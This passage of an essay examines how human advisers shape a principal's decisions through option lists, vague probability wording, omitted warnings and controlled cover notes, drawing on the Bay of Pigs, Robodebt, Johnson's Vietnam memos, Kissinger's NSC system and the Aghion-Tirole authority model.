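Three former officials, Friend, Karlin and DeJonge Schulman (2020), accept the report in *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* and explain why the practice is dangerous. Staff spend much less time planning an option they do not expect anyone to choose. Before a strike of this kind, the State Department would normally consider evacuating Americans from the region, and the intelligence agencies would assess the threat to American personnel. The former officials argue that the administration skipped much of this work. After the strike, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and the Iraqi parliament voted to expel American forces. Two earlier administrations had considered killing Soleimani and decided against it.

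A drafter who adds an extreme option may also be taking a larger risk than he realises. Hardly anyone in the experiments chose a decoy, but about a fifth of the students chose the most expensive camera. An extreme option is better than the others in some way, and a principal who cares most about that will choose it. Killing Soleimani was the most forceful response available to a president who was angry about looking weak. Trump had rejected it once, but he still knew about it when the pictures from Baghdad arrived.

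Friend and colleagues conclude that bad options should not reach the president's desk, but somebody has to decide which options are bad. Mullen thought the option of sending 20,000 troops was bad and tried to keep it from Obama, who wanted to see it. A less restrictive rule would let drafters include an option they dislike if they have planned it properly and are willing to see it carried out. McChrystal's option of 85,000 troops would have failed this test, because the troops did not exist. His smallest option, 10,000 trainers, would have needed to pass, because Obama came close to choosing it.

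## How wording, omission and summary shape the choice

Obama found the weak points in his four Afghan options partly because he had the generals in the room and kept questioning them. A minister reading alone has only what the drafter wrote about each option, so the drafter can influence her choice without changing the list. Suppose the ferry memo includes an option to hand the route to a private company. The drafter might write that the chances of finding one are "reasonable", which some readers would take to mean likely and others doubtful. He might leave out that the last private operator went bankrupt, or cut five pages on winter weather to a line about "some disruption".

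The writer could be trying to sell the option, but an official who is unsure of the facts, follows office custom or has only one page might write the same thing. It helps to know what the writer meant and what the readers understood. Both are on record for the American plan to invade Cuba in 1961, because an official inquiry questioned many of the people involved within weeks of the invasion's failure.

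### What "a fair chance" meant

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the CIA was already training Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. It planned to land them near the town of Trinidad, on Cuba's south coast, and switched to the Bay of Pigs only in March. On 3 February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the Trinidad plan for Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, in a paper the State Department later published as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*. The last of its 17 conclusions was that the plan, despite its shortcomings, had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

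*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) traces how people interpreted the phrase "fair chance". David Gray, the brigadier general who wrote the paper, later said he had meant it as a warning, much as a C on a test means a fair performance. Some fifteen years after the Bay of Pigs invasion, he told the historian Peter Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at roughly three in ten, and he still regretted not insisting on figures. But David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, said when asked how he had understood the phrase that the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

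At a workshop run by the forecasting company Good Judgment, participants took "fair chance" to mean anything from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*. The exercise was informal and participants had little context beyond the phrase, but the median was twice the 30% Gray gave Wyden.

A difference of that size can reverse a decision. If failure would hurt the United States as much as success would help it, an invasion with a 60% chance of success is worth trying, and one with a 30% chance is not. At 30%, the benefit of success would have to be more than 2.3 times the harm from failure (70 ÷ 30).

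A number might still not have stopped the invasion, because McNamara had apparently understood the warning and supported the plan anyway. He told the inquiry led by General Maxwell Taylor that he had thought the operation marginal, and that the Chiefs themselves thought it marginal but good enough to carry out. According to the notes of his evidence in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, which are not verbatim, he reasoned that if the exiles came home, people would conclude that the United States was unwilling to help others fight communism. He also thought there might never be another chance to remove Castro without using Americans, and that if the landing failed the exiles could carry on as guerrillas.

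Gray's account warrants some caution, because he gave Wyden the figure long after the invasion had become known as a disaster. His paper reads less like a warning than he remembered. The Chiefs wrote that the airborne assault "should be successful" and that the landing should succeed even against light opposition. They called their assessment of the initial military phase favourable. Friedman quotes another historian, James Rasenberger, who thinks the report on balance came across as an endorsement.

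Gray seems to have chosen the word out of caution. Nothing in the record suggests that he was trying to sell the plan. Earle Wheeler, who directed the Joint Staff at the time, told the inquiry that the evaluation rested only on hearsay. Gray's officers had taken their information about the exiles from a briefing three days earlier, and a percentage might have implied more precision than they had. They were also commenting on another agency's plan. Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said their role was to appraise the plan and offer constructive criticism, not to approve it. The notes of his evidence are in GlobalSecurity.org's copy of the State Department's Cuba volume.

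After the CIA moved the landing, the Chiefs used the same word for a worse plan. Lemnitzer said he could "put words together" and call the new plan's chance less than fair, but that the Chiefs had actually thought it fair, "but of a lower grade than Trinidad". Two plans can both be "fair" when one is worse, just as some Cs are lower than others, but a president who heard "fair" both times would not have known that the odds had dropped.

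Expressing probabilities as numbers also has problems. In April 2011 Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, and the agency's deputy director thought about 60%. Teams assigned to argue the sceptical case went as low as 30 or 40%. Obama reportedly said at the time that the debate had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, later called such percentages "not particularly meaningful" because they are all subjective judgment. On this view, vague wording at least reflects how little anyone knows.

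Friedman disagrees. He draws on experiments with hundreds of national security professionals to argue that explicit estimates make decision makers more cautious about risking lives and resources. Obama could also see from the figures how far apart his advisers were on the odds. Kennedy knew that the CIA and Thomas Mann, a State Department official, held different views of the invasion. But the Chiefs' phrase "fair chance" hid a difference within the military, because Gray and Shoup could both accept it without discovering that they meant different things by it. A drafter who is unsure of a number can give a range, such as "between one in five and two in five", which is still vague but which nobody would read as 60%.

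### How the conditions fell away

The phrase "fair chance" also lost some of its meaning between the back of the Chiefs' paper and the front. In an annex, Gray's officers divided the exiles' mission into three parts: landing, holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and set off uprisings, and joining the guerrillas if the Cuban army drove them out. The officers expected the exiles to manage the landing and, if necessary, the retreat. They described only holding the beachhead and starting uprisings as having a fair chance, and this part depended on how many Cubans turned against Castro, which they listed as unknown.

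In the conclusions, the Chiefs applied the phrase to the whole plan. They kept the condition, writing in the thirteenth conclusion that without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead, and in the sixteenth that ultimate success obviously depended on one or the other. But the seventeenth, which gave the verdict, mentioned neither, so a busy reader who turned straight to it would have missed the condition.

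The condition would have told that reader a good deal about the odds. McNamara recalled that the chance of uprisings was thought to be perhaps four or five in ten. Lemnitzer said no reinforcements were coming, so the plan's chance of overthrowing Castro could hardly have been better than that. Suppose the exiles had two chances in three of winning once an uprising began. Their overall chance would then be

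0.45 × 0.67 = 0.30

This is the figure Gray remembered. The two-in-three figure is an assumption, and a different one would change the result, but no assumption about the fighting could raise it to 60%.

The Chiefs' practical objections were also easier to overlook than their verdict. None of the rifle companies had done any amphibious training. Only 18 of the 826 men in the ground force had jobs in supply, and the Chiefs wrote that the supply plans would be inadequate against "moderate, determined resistance." At their request, a team of officers inspected the force and found several weaknesses, mainly in supply, and the Joint Staff sent a lieutenant colonel to help. But in the weeks that followed, high-ranking officials quoted the "fair chance" rather than the objections, and Friedman found that supporters of the invasion repeatedly cited it in their briefing papers.

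Richard Bissell, the CIA official running the operation, was more optimistic. In a February paper quoted in an Amark Foundation chronology, he gave the exiles "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro. This was his own judgment, not a misquotation of the Chiefs. But a president reading quickly could easily have taken Bissell's "good" and the Chiefs' "fair" as agreement between the two agencies.

People who are not arguing for an option also change its conditions when they summarise it. According to the State Department's official summary of the documents, *Summary of Print Volume X*, the Chiefs concluded that the plan had a fair chance if significant local support developed within the first two days. The Chiefs did tie success to local support, but they set no two-day limit on it in any of their 17 conclusions. They wrote that the Cuban army could move substantial forces to the area by the second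 day after the landing, and the summariser may have combined the two points.

When Kennedy and his advisers discussed the evaluation on 8 February, he did focus on one of the Chiefs' points, which was what would happen if the invasion failed at first. He told Taylor's group in May that he had always taken comfort from the idea that the exiles could become guerrillas. At Trinidad this was at least plausible, because the Escambray Mountains were nearby and an estimated 660 guerrillas were operating within 25 miles. After the landing site moved to the Bay of Pigs, the swamp that Gelb and Halperin described lay between the exiles and the mountains, but the CIA's leaders kept saying that the exiles could become guerrillas. Wheeler admitted that the Joint Staff had not studied in detail whether anyone could live as a guerrilla there. His staff had heard that it was guerrilla country and repeated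 it. When Lemnitzer's questioners told him that the fallback had never really existed, he replied, "Then we were badly misinformed."

Clear writing did not always help either. In March the Chiefs compared three alternatives to Trinidad. They wrote that the Bay of Pigs was the most feasible, but that none was as feasible as the original plan. McNamara told the inquiry that the Chiefs had preferred the Bay of Pigs. Lemnitzer could not understand how he got that impression, and one questioner blamed "too many papers". McNamara may have remembered only the first statement. Kennedy had understood that the Chiefs preferred Trinidad on military grounds, but he complained that they could have told him "more forcibly" that the new plan would fail without control of the air.

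Lemnitzer and Wheeler had reasons to stress the warnings they had given, and Kennedy had reasons to remember them as faint. But the paper of 3 February was written before the failure, so readers can compare its annex with its conclusions without relying on anyone's later account.

### The missing line about the law

The conditions on the Cuban plan were lost without anyone needing to hide anything. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a minister received a warning that did not appear in the paper sent to his cabinet colleagues a few weeks later.

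Welfare recipients in Australia report their income every fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which uses it to work out their payments. Under Robodebt, the department compared these reports with tax records, which often gave only a yearly total. When recipients did not supply better evidence, it spread the total evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the department would treat her as having earned that much in each fortnight on benefits, although she had truthfully reported earning nothing, and send her a bill.

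A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a retired judge, reported on the scheme in July 2023. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had advised that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the law. In a February 2015 brief on the idea, the Department of Human Services told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the law would have to change. The proposal he took to cabinet colleagues the following month stated that no new legislation was needed and did not explain that the department would average people's income. Holmes found that the department's plan had not changed.

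She found that Morrison knew the plan still involved averaging and had recently read that it needed legislation, but did nothing to find out why that warning no longer applied, and so allowed the cabinet to be misled. She also found that the head of the Department of Human Services knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because she knew that Morrison wanted the scheme and that it could not save the promised money without averaging. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

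Omitting the warning changed the decision ministers thought they were making. Had it been included, they would have had to consider whether to ask parliament to let the government calculate debts from an average, and somebody would probably have asked whether that was fair. Instead, the proposal looked like a better way to collect money people already owed. Morrison's colleagues had no reason to notice the omission, since they were comparing the proposal with other ways to save money, not with an earlier brief. Morrison had seen both the brief and the proposal, which is why Holmes blamed him for not asking about the change.

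Lack of space cannot explain this omission, because it takes only one line to say whether a proposal needs legislation, and the drafters used that line to give the opposite answer. Caution cannot explain it either, since a cautious official would have kept the warning. Some of the people who handled the paper later may have left the omission uncorrected out of habit. An official who read only the new description could reasonably have concluded that the department had dropped averaging, and would have had no reason to reopen the question.

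The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was not valid, and stopped relying on averaging. By then it had demanded money from more than 400,000 people.

### What departments stress

Inquiries mostly examine papers that came before failures, so the Bay of Pigs and Robodebt cannot show how common such problems are. Schub studied American crises regardless of how they ended, identifying 61 occasions from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration when a president and his advisers considered using force. He collected 5,404 separate statements by 176 people from 382 documents, which were either memos to the president or records of meetings the president attended.

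He first measured what the advisers talked about. He sorted 475 passages by hand into military ones, about matters such as the size and location of enemy forces, and political ones, about matters such as the enemy leader's support at home or willingness to go on fighting. He then trained a program to sort the rest, and it agreed with the hand coding 88% of the time. He scored each department's advice in each crisis from 0 (entirely military) to 1 (entirely political). The average was 0.55, and State Department officials scored at least 0.09 higher than officials from elsewhere.

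The gap could be much wider in a particular crisis. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, advice from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs scored 0.35, while the State Department's scored 0.89. Defense officials compared airstrikes with mining North Korean harbours, while the diplomats considered how the Soviet Union would react and how North Korea might answer a diplomatic approach. A president who heard only one of these groups would have received accurate but incomplete advice.

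Schub also counted words that express uncertainty, using a list of 96 that includes "approximately" and "possibility". They made up 5.6% of the State Department's words and 5.0% of everyone else's, a difference of about six words per thousand. The gap was larger when he compared the State Department only with military specialists.

| State Department officials compared with | Extra uncertainty in their advice |
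|---|---|
| All other advisers | 12% (± 11) |
| The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs | 18% (± 14) |
| The same two, with each side discussing its own speciality | 38% (± 27) |

The margins of error are wide, so the direction of the differences matters more than their exact size. The subject under discussion seems to explain most of the difference. Counting tanks is easier than judging whether a government will collapse, and Schub found that advisers in every department used more uncertain words when they discussed politics. Expertise may also contribute, since State Department officials were especially uncertain about political questions, perhaps because they knew the limits of their knowledge. He also found a small difference on military subjects, which might reflect the diplomats' habits or temperament.

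In their paper on Cuba, the Chiefs were confident about the parts of the plan that soldiers know how to judge, such as the airborne assault, and less sure about the uprising. A reader may give more weight to the parts the writer sounds surer about, but Kennedy's plan depended far more on the uprising than on the parachutists.

The advisers' departments did not reliably predict which policy they supported. Schub hand-coded and compared the positions of senior civilians at State and Defense in each crisis. In nearly half of the cases there was no real difference between them. Defense wanted the more aggressive policy in 30% of cases and State in 25%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If officials chose and worded their information mainly to promote a departmental policy, the two departments should have disagreed more predictably. So a diplomat who fills a memo with an enemy's domestic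 politics is probably reporting what his job has taught him, and the president can correct for it by asking someone with a different job.

Schub thinks that George W. Bush got too little advice on Iraqi politics before invading Iraq in 2003, because his planning limited what he heard from the departments best able to judge it. Schub uses this to explain why Bush reportedly wondered aloud why the people of Basra were not cheering the arriving troops. This can happen even if no memo is slanted. The officials a president still consults can each write accurately about what they know and still leave him with little idea of what will follow the fighting.

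Schub's study measures what advisers told presidents, but not how presidents used the advice. The framing experiments give some idea of how politicians respond to what they are told, although the participants could not ask anyone questions. Schub's count of uncertain words cannot show whether an adviser was right to be uncertain. His comparison of policies excludes military officers because they have conflicting reasons to favour or oppose force, so it cannot show whether generals push for war more often than diplomats do.

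## Who writes the cover note and controls the flow of paper

When several departments advise a minister, the person who assembles their papers can influence how she reads them. Suppose a minister responsible for a ferry service asks the transport and finance departments to write separately, invites a letter from the islanders, and forbids anyone to edit the papers. Her private secretary puts all three in her red box with a half-page note on top, saying that the islanders make a moving case and that she will probably want to side with the finance department. She receives everyone's views unedited, but she reads the note first and may read little else if she is tired or busy.

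The secretary has read the other writers' papers, but they have not seen his note, so they will not know to correct him if he has misjudged the islanders' argument. McGeorge Bundy was in the same position under Lyndon Johnson, as was Henry Kissinger under Richard Nixon. Enough of their notes are now public to show how they used it.

### Bundy's notes to Johnson

In December 1964 Johnson made the bombing of North Vietnam conditional on a better government in Saigon. By late January there was still no such government, and Saigon had just had what Bundy called a minor coup. Bundy and Robert McNamara asked to see Johnson on the morning of 27 January, and Bundy sent him a memo to read first. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, Bundy (1965) wrote that both men were "pretty well convinced that our current policy can lead only to disastrous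 defeat". He thought the United States could either use its military power to force the communists to change their policy, or negotiate and salvage "what little can be preserved" without much more military risk. He and McNamara tended to favour the first, but they wanted staff to study both and argue them out in front of the president.

Bundy was open about his preference, and he asked for the opposing case. But he described the first course by what it might achieve and the second by how little it would save. He also left out a third option, continuing Johnson's existing policy, which Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, still supported.

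Bundy did report Rusk's view in a short paragraph near the end. He wrote that Rusk accepted that the situation was unravelling and did not claim that anyone could stop it, but thought escalation and withdrawal would both be so bad that the government had to make its present policy work. "This would be good if it was possible," Bundy added. "Bob and I do not think it is." The summary may well be accurate, but Rusk would probably have started with the dangers of escalation rather than his concessions, and he would not have ended with Bundy's rebuttal.

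McNamara noted on another copy that Johnson had read the memo before he met them, and that Rusk was at the meeting. So Rusk could defend his position, but only after the president had read the rebuttal. The bombing began the following month. Bundy's memo was probably only part of the reason, since several other officials had reached the same conclusion by the end of January.

Despite the bombing, the Viet Cong had regained the initiative by the summer, according to the Pentagon historians' account in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for 44 battalions, 34 of them American. Four of Johnson's advisers wrote papers dated 1 July. McNamara proposed to expand the war, Rusk insisted on holding South Vietnam, and William Bundy, McGeorge's brother, offered what he called a "middle way". George Ball, Rusk's deputy,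 wanted to get out. Ball (1965), in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, doubted that the United States could stop the communists from uniting the country. He opened by telling Johnson that "no one can assure you that we can beat the Viet Cong", however many troops he sent, as quoted by the diplomatic history organisation ADST.

The introduction to *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, a telephone call transcribed by Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, describes a memo that McGeorge Bundy wrote the evening before to prepare Johnson to discuss the papers with his advisers that morning. Bundy suggested that Johnson would want to listen hard to Ball "and then reject his proposal".

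Johnson had every view in front of him, including the one Bundy disliked. But a president who has planned to reject a proposal can listen to it attentively without comparing it with the others, and its author may leave thinking he has had a fair hearing. The other three advisers all wanted to stay in the war, so once Johnson set Ball's paper aside, he would only be choosing how to fight.

Bundy may have been predicting Johnson's reaction rather than trying to influence it, since he knew Johnson well and was writing about what the president would want to do. Johnson could not easily have told the difference either. A note that anticipates the reader's opinion may also lead him to hold it more firmly than he would have on his own.

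Johnson had in any case read beyond the note. He told McNamara on the telephone that he was "pretty depressed reading all these proposals". McNamara replied that the advisers had deliberately not compromised their views, so that he could see the whole range. The Working Group had not shown him the whole range in 1964. Johnson then raised doubts much like Ball's. He asked whether the United States could be sure of winning even if it used everything it had, or whether three Viet Cong could "come in and tear us up" and keep the war going indefinitely.

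But Johnson put these questions to McNamara, who had written the paper in favour of sending the troops. When Johnson asked whether Rusk agreed with McNamara, McNamara said he thought so, and described Rusk as a hard-liner who would accept a general war if nothing else could hold South Vietnam. Johnson also asked whom he should consult about the plans. McNamara admitted he had not thought about it and promised some ideas later that day. In one telephone call he had summarised a colleague's opinion for the president and been asked to suggest whom to consult next, much like the writer of a cover note.

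The meeting lasted nearly two hours, and William Bundy recorded that Johnson gave no direct sign of what he would decide. By the end of the month he had approved a large increase in troops. McGeorge Bundy later said, in an interview for the LBJ Presidential Library (1969), that taking Ball's side in 1965 would have meant going against Rusk, McNamara and himself.

### Why Ball's memos gave ground

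Ball kept sending Johnson memos until the middle of 1966. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Interview II* (1971), he warned future readers that they would see him retreat, memo by memo, from his original position, which was to cut American losses and leave. Each time he wrote, Johnson had made further decisions, and Ball usually accepted them. He said that challenging them would have been futile and that accepting them was "tactically necessary if I were to have any credibility with my colleagues whatever". Anyone who read only the later memos might think he approved of much of the war.

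These concessions made it easier for a cover note to play down Ball's dissent. An honest note on his first memo, in October 1964, would have had to report that a senior official doubted the whole enterprise, whereas one on a 1966 memo could have listed several points he no longer disputed. Nobody had to distort his views, because he had already limited his arguments to those his colleagues would listen to.

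Ball also said he never sent Johnson anything without first sending it to McNamara, Bundy and Rusk "to give them a crack at it". This was fair to them, but it gave three people who disagreed with him a chance to stop a memo. During the bombing pause at the end of 1965, he drafted a proposal to start talks by secretly approaching other governments about a six-power conference. Both copies in the file carry the words "Not sent" and Rusk's initials, in Rusk's handwriting. Ball could not remember the episode, but he supposed that Rusk had been so opposed that they had decided not to bother the president. To the best of Ball's knowledge, it was the only memo in the file that Johnson never received.

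An earlier proposal got further. On 21 April 1965, at a meeting about sending more troops, Ball told Johnson that it might be possible to move the contest "from the battlefield to the ballot", and offered to write a paper on it. Johnson asked for it by the end of the afternoon. Ball delivered it, then spent two weeks with Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, turning it into a detailed plan for a political settlement. He secretly sent a young aide to Saigon to show the plan to the American embassy. The senior diplomats there "threw cold water all over it", because they thought even raising the subject seriously with the South Vietnamese government would be awkward. Johnson had asked for the original paper himself, but the plan depended on officials in Saigon who did not want to carry it out.

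Around this time Johnson consulted a group of elder statesmen, who urged him to be tougher. He then turned to Ball and asked, "All right, George, what's your contrary opinion?" Ball gave it and made no impression. His reputation guaranteed him a hearing but also made him easy to discount, because everybody already knew what he would say.

In March 1968, soon after the communists attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, a similar group met again, with Ball now a member, and many of them reversed their advice. The night before the group advised Johnson, three officials gave it a pessimistic briefing, so unlike the usual "stylized" ones that Ball thought people were "at long last telling the truth". Walt Rostow, who by then had Bundy's old job, complained that the briefing had been unfair, and Ball understood that Johnson tried to have the officials repeat it to him. Both the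 fighting and the briefing had changed people's minds, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but Rostow evidently thought it mattered who had briefed the group and what they had said.

### Kissinger's plan for real options

Before Nixon took office, Kissinger tried to design a better way of advising a president. In a memo to Nixon of 27 December 1968, published in the State Department's *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972* (2006), he wrote that Johnson made his main decisions at a Tuesday lunch with a few advisers, without a formal agenda or staff papers. The lunches were quick and frank, but nothing guaranteed that anyone had considered all the alternatives, and the departments were often unsure afterwards what Johnson had decided. Robert Pursley, a colonel who worked for the secretary of defense, confirmed much of this, recalling that the secretary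 sometimes received the list of topics only three or four hours before the lunch.

Kissinger thought the president should receive "all the realistic alternatives", the costs and benefits of each, and the recommendations of every interested agency. He wanted the papers to offer a wide range of politically and administratively feasible options and to avoid "the all-too-frequent practice of setting up extreme alternatives as straw men" to favor the course the drafter wanted. A decade later, he joked in his memoirs about this way of promoting the middle option.

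Roger Morris, who served on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee for foreign and defence policy, credited Morton Halperin with drafting the plan. Halperin, the former Pentagon official who had warned against believing what memo writers say, gave his own account in an unpublished paper, which Daalder and Destler (1999) summarise in *The Nixon Administration National Security Council*. Halperin wanted to secure the president's control of foreign policy and to give him real analysis and options.

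1. Kissinger's office sends the departments a National Security Study Memorandum, which orders a study of some question.
2. Officials from the interested departments, often chaired by an assistant secretary of state, write a paper that sets out the alternatives with their costs and consequences.
3. A Review Group chaired by Kissinger checks that the subject deserves the council's attention, that the paper includes all the relevant alternatives, and that its facts are accurate.
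4. The president and his senior advisers discuss the paper at a meeting of the council.
5. The president decides, and a National Security Decision Memorandum tells the departments what he wants and why.

Kissinger wrote that the Review Group should frame the issues and not look for a compromise "which hides alternatives". The Working Group of 1964 might have produced more distinct options under that rule.

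### How the plan gave its manager control

Kissinger took part in almost every step. He could decide which questions the departments studied and, in consultation with the secretary of state, what the council discussed. As chairman of the Review Group, he could send a paper back for another option or question whether an existing one was feasible. His staff combined the departments' papers into the version the council read. They could also hire consultants to study delicate subjects "without arousing concern within the Departments". The plan did not require him to show the departments the private memo he put on top of their paper when it went to Nixon.

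Nixon approved the plan itself in this way. Kissinger apologised for the length of his memo and attached a short outline of each part with a recommendation beside it. Nixon marked his approval on the outline, and his only change was to remove the director of the CIA from the Review Group.

The State Department then objected. Its officials had chaired the main foreign affairs committees under Johnson, and they would now, in effect, be sending their papers to Kissinger. On 7 January Kissinger sent Nixon a covering memo with two attachments. The first set out the diplomats' arguments fairly fully in seven points, including that their department already had the experienced staff and that ambassadors abroad reported to it. The second gave Kissinger's replies, including that diplomats were good at compromising differences and poor at planning. In the covering memo he advised Nixon that it would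 not be helpful to begin with a bureaucratic disagreement over something Nixon had already decided.

Bundy had treated Rusk's opinion in much the same way, stating it and then answering it. But this time the argument was about who would handle all the later papers. Nixon had also received a counter-proposal from Elliot Richardson, the incoming under secretary of state, in Richardson's own words. On 13 January Nixon rejected almost all of it and called this his "firm and definite decision".

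Melvin Laird, the incoming secretary of defense, warned Kissinger in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense-Designate Laird* (Laird, 1969) that the plan would create a "closed loop", in which all intelligence passed through Kissinger and his staff. This could cut off both the president and the cabinet from the intelligence agencies. Laird predicted that senior officials would start going around the system to see Nixon directly. Kissinger later called this a smoke screen. By his account, Laird wanted only the CIA director at council meetings and the right to propose studies, and Kissinger gave him both.

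A day earlier, however, Kissinger's military assistant, Alexander Haig, had proposed a system much like Laird's loop. Haig recommended that in business hours all information for the president go through Kissinger where possible. After Nixon's morning reading, Kissinger would brief him and "comment on and interpret the reports". Haig wanted to keep cabinet members from reaching Nixon first with important news. "Information is power", he wrote, and the departments would try to hold it back to strengthen their own secretaries. The White House received 600 to 700 cables a day and at least another 1,200 departmental messages, so somebody had to sort them, but whoever did so would also decide what counted as important.

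Kissinger's best argument was that departments have interests of their own. Only the president's own staff would make sure he received every option, he told Nixon, and "if the President wants to control policy, he must control the policy making machinery". General Andrew Goodpaster, who had been Eisenhower's staff secretary and helped with the plan, thought even this understated Nixon's intentions. He told Daalder and Destler that Nixon "was going to do foreign policy" himself. On that view, Kissinger's power over the papers was a tool Nixon had chosen for his own use.

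Staff can still misjudge what the president wants. On a later visit to Washington, Nixon's aides, whom Goodpaster called the "Palace Guard", could find no time for him. He asked them to let the president know that he was in town and that they couldn't fit him in. Nixon called and asked him to come straight over. When Goodpaster got up to leave, Nixon told him to sit down and spent 20 or 30 minutes explaining his plans for the Middle East.

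### What became of the studies

Officials soon complained that the studies kept them busy and changed nothing, according to Landau's *Kissinger in the White House*, published in 1971 in *The Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper of the university where Kissinger had taught. The first study, on Vietnam, consisted of a list of options and a long list of questions about how the war was going. Kissinger sent the same questions to several departments, including some that did not normally deal with the subject. For example, he asked the CIA to assess the South Vietnamese army, which had always been the American military command's job.

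Asking more than one department the same question was a good way to find out what people really thought. A department that knows another is answering the same question has more reason to be careful, and Landau thinks many estimates became more honest. The military command stopped justifying its ground operations by claiming that it was wearing the enemy down. A president who had received only one agreed estimate would probably not have learned that anyone doubted it.

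But the answers were so bulky that Kissinger's own staff had trouble sorting them. "They had us tied up here for months and months," a State Department official told Landau, and wondered whether anyone had used the studies to make policy. According to Landau, Nixon and Kissinger had taken the crucial steps in their foreign policy before the departments finished writing. He believes this was deliberate, and that Kissinger used the studies to keep the bureaucracy out of the way.

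Landau also reports that Kissinger removed immediate withdrawal from the list of Vietnam options before the council saw it. This left his own plan, to hand the fighting gradually to the South Vietnamese, as the most moderate option on the list. If Landau is right, Kissinger did to the list roughly what Lawrence Summers later did to the stimulus memo, and his own rules gave him an excuse. He had promised the president every option that was politically and administratively feasible, and he could rule out a quick withdrawal as infeasible because he thought it would ruin American credibility.

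Most of Landau's sources were unnamed officials, many of whom had lost influence to Kissinger. Nixon's dislike of withdrawal may also have mattered more than the list. Halperin, by contrast, remembered the early system working well for about nine months, until around the time he left the staff, and then falling apart. He had helped design it, so he had reasons to place its decline after his departure. Both accounts may be partly true, since a study can give a president useful information and also keep its writers too busy to interfere.

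### Information before the October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, surprising the White House. Ahne and McBrien, in *Henry Kissinger, Bureaucratic Politics, and the 1973 War*, blame this partly on how Nixon and Kissinger had arranged their flow of information. Nixon accepted intelligence briefings only from the CIA director, not from lower-ranking officers, and Kissinger or one of his senior aides screened the agency's reports before they reached Nixon. While the State Department was trying to arrange talks between Egypt and Israel, Kissinger had a secret line to Hafiz Ismail, the national security adviser to President Anwar el-Sadat of Egypt. Kissinger thought delay would make the Arabs more moderate, and he told the Israeli ambassador that he meant "to say next to nothing" to Ismail. Rogers, the secretary of state, and his diplomats did not know that Kissinger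 was working against them.

The evidence that Kissinger controlled the flow of reports is quite strong, since Ahne and McBrien draw on a CIA history as well as Kissinger's memoirs. Their claim that this blinded the White House is weaker, because American and Israeli intelligence analysts also thought an attack unlikely. Most of their reports would have reassured Nixon even if he had read them unscreened. Kissinger had also become secretary of state two weeks before the 1973 war while keeping his White House post, so by then there was no rival department to warn the president.

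Kissinger may have done more damage by withholding information from the analysts. In a critique of the crisis that October, CIA director William Colby asked him for more information about policy so that the agency could do better analysis. An analyst who does not know that Egypt has privately approached Washington, or that Washington has stalled, will find it harder to guess that Egypt has given up on talks. Kissinger then receives the mistaken judgment and has no independent reason to doubt it.

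### Why a busy principal accepts this

Nixon chose Kissinger's system after hearing the objections to it, and Johnson kept asking the advocates to summarise each other's arguments. Neither was necessarily careless, and *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, explains why. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

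In their model, a minister and an official consider several possible projects. Some of these would be disastrous, so nobody wants to choose blindly, and the minister can always do nothing. Each of them may study the projects. The minister learns enough to judge them all with probability E, and the official does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he thinks. If only he is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because she expects it to be better than nothing and cannot safely pick another. If neither of them is informed, nothing happens. So the official has real authority with probability

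(1 − E) × e

If E is 0.3 and e is 0.8, the official has real authority with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the minister signs a hundred decisions, she will choose for herself in about 30, approve the official's choice in 56, and leave things alone in 14.

She accepts this because the alternative is worse. If her own favourite project is worth 100 to her, the official's favourite 75, and doing nothing 0, she gets an average of 0.3 × 100 + 0.56 × 75 = 72 from each decision. She would get only 30 if she approved only projects she had studied herself.

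She could also read more, raising E to 0.5. If the official worked as hard as before, she would get 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 75, or 80. The extra reading is worth doing if she values the hours it takes at less than 8, counting everything else she could have done with them. But the official works partly for the chance to get his way, and her extra reading cuts the probability that she leaves the decision to him from 0.7 to 0.5. If his effort falls in the same proportion, e drops from 0.8 to about 0.57, and she ends up with about 71, slightly less than before.

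The result changes if they want different things.

| Worth to her of the official's favourite | E = 0.3, e = 0.8 | E = 0.5, he works as hard | E = 0.5, he works less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 72 | 80 | 71 |
| 25 | 44 | 60 | 57 |

When the official's preferred option is worth only 25 to the minister, she is clearly better off reading more, even if that discourages him. Reading is also more worthwhile when the stakes are higher, because the gains grow with the importance of the decision while the hours required do not. It is therefore sensible for a minister to trust her officials on payroll contracts but study a decision about war herself. Signing everything is sensible only if her officials want nearly what she wants.

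Aghion and Tirole also point out that being overloaded can help a superior, because subordinates who know she will not interfere have more reason to work hard. In the first row of the table, if she read nothing, the official would almost certainly find a project, and she would get about 75. But she cannot easily promise not to look, because he knows beforehand that she will gain by checking his work once he has done it.

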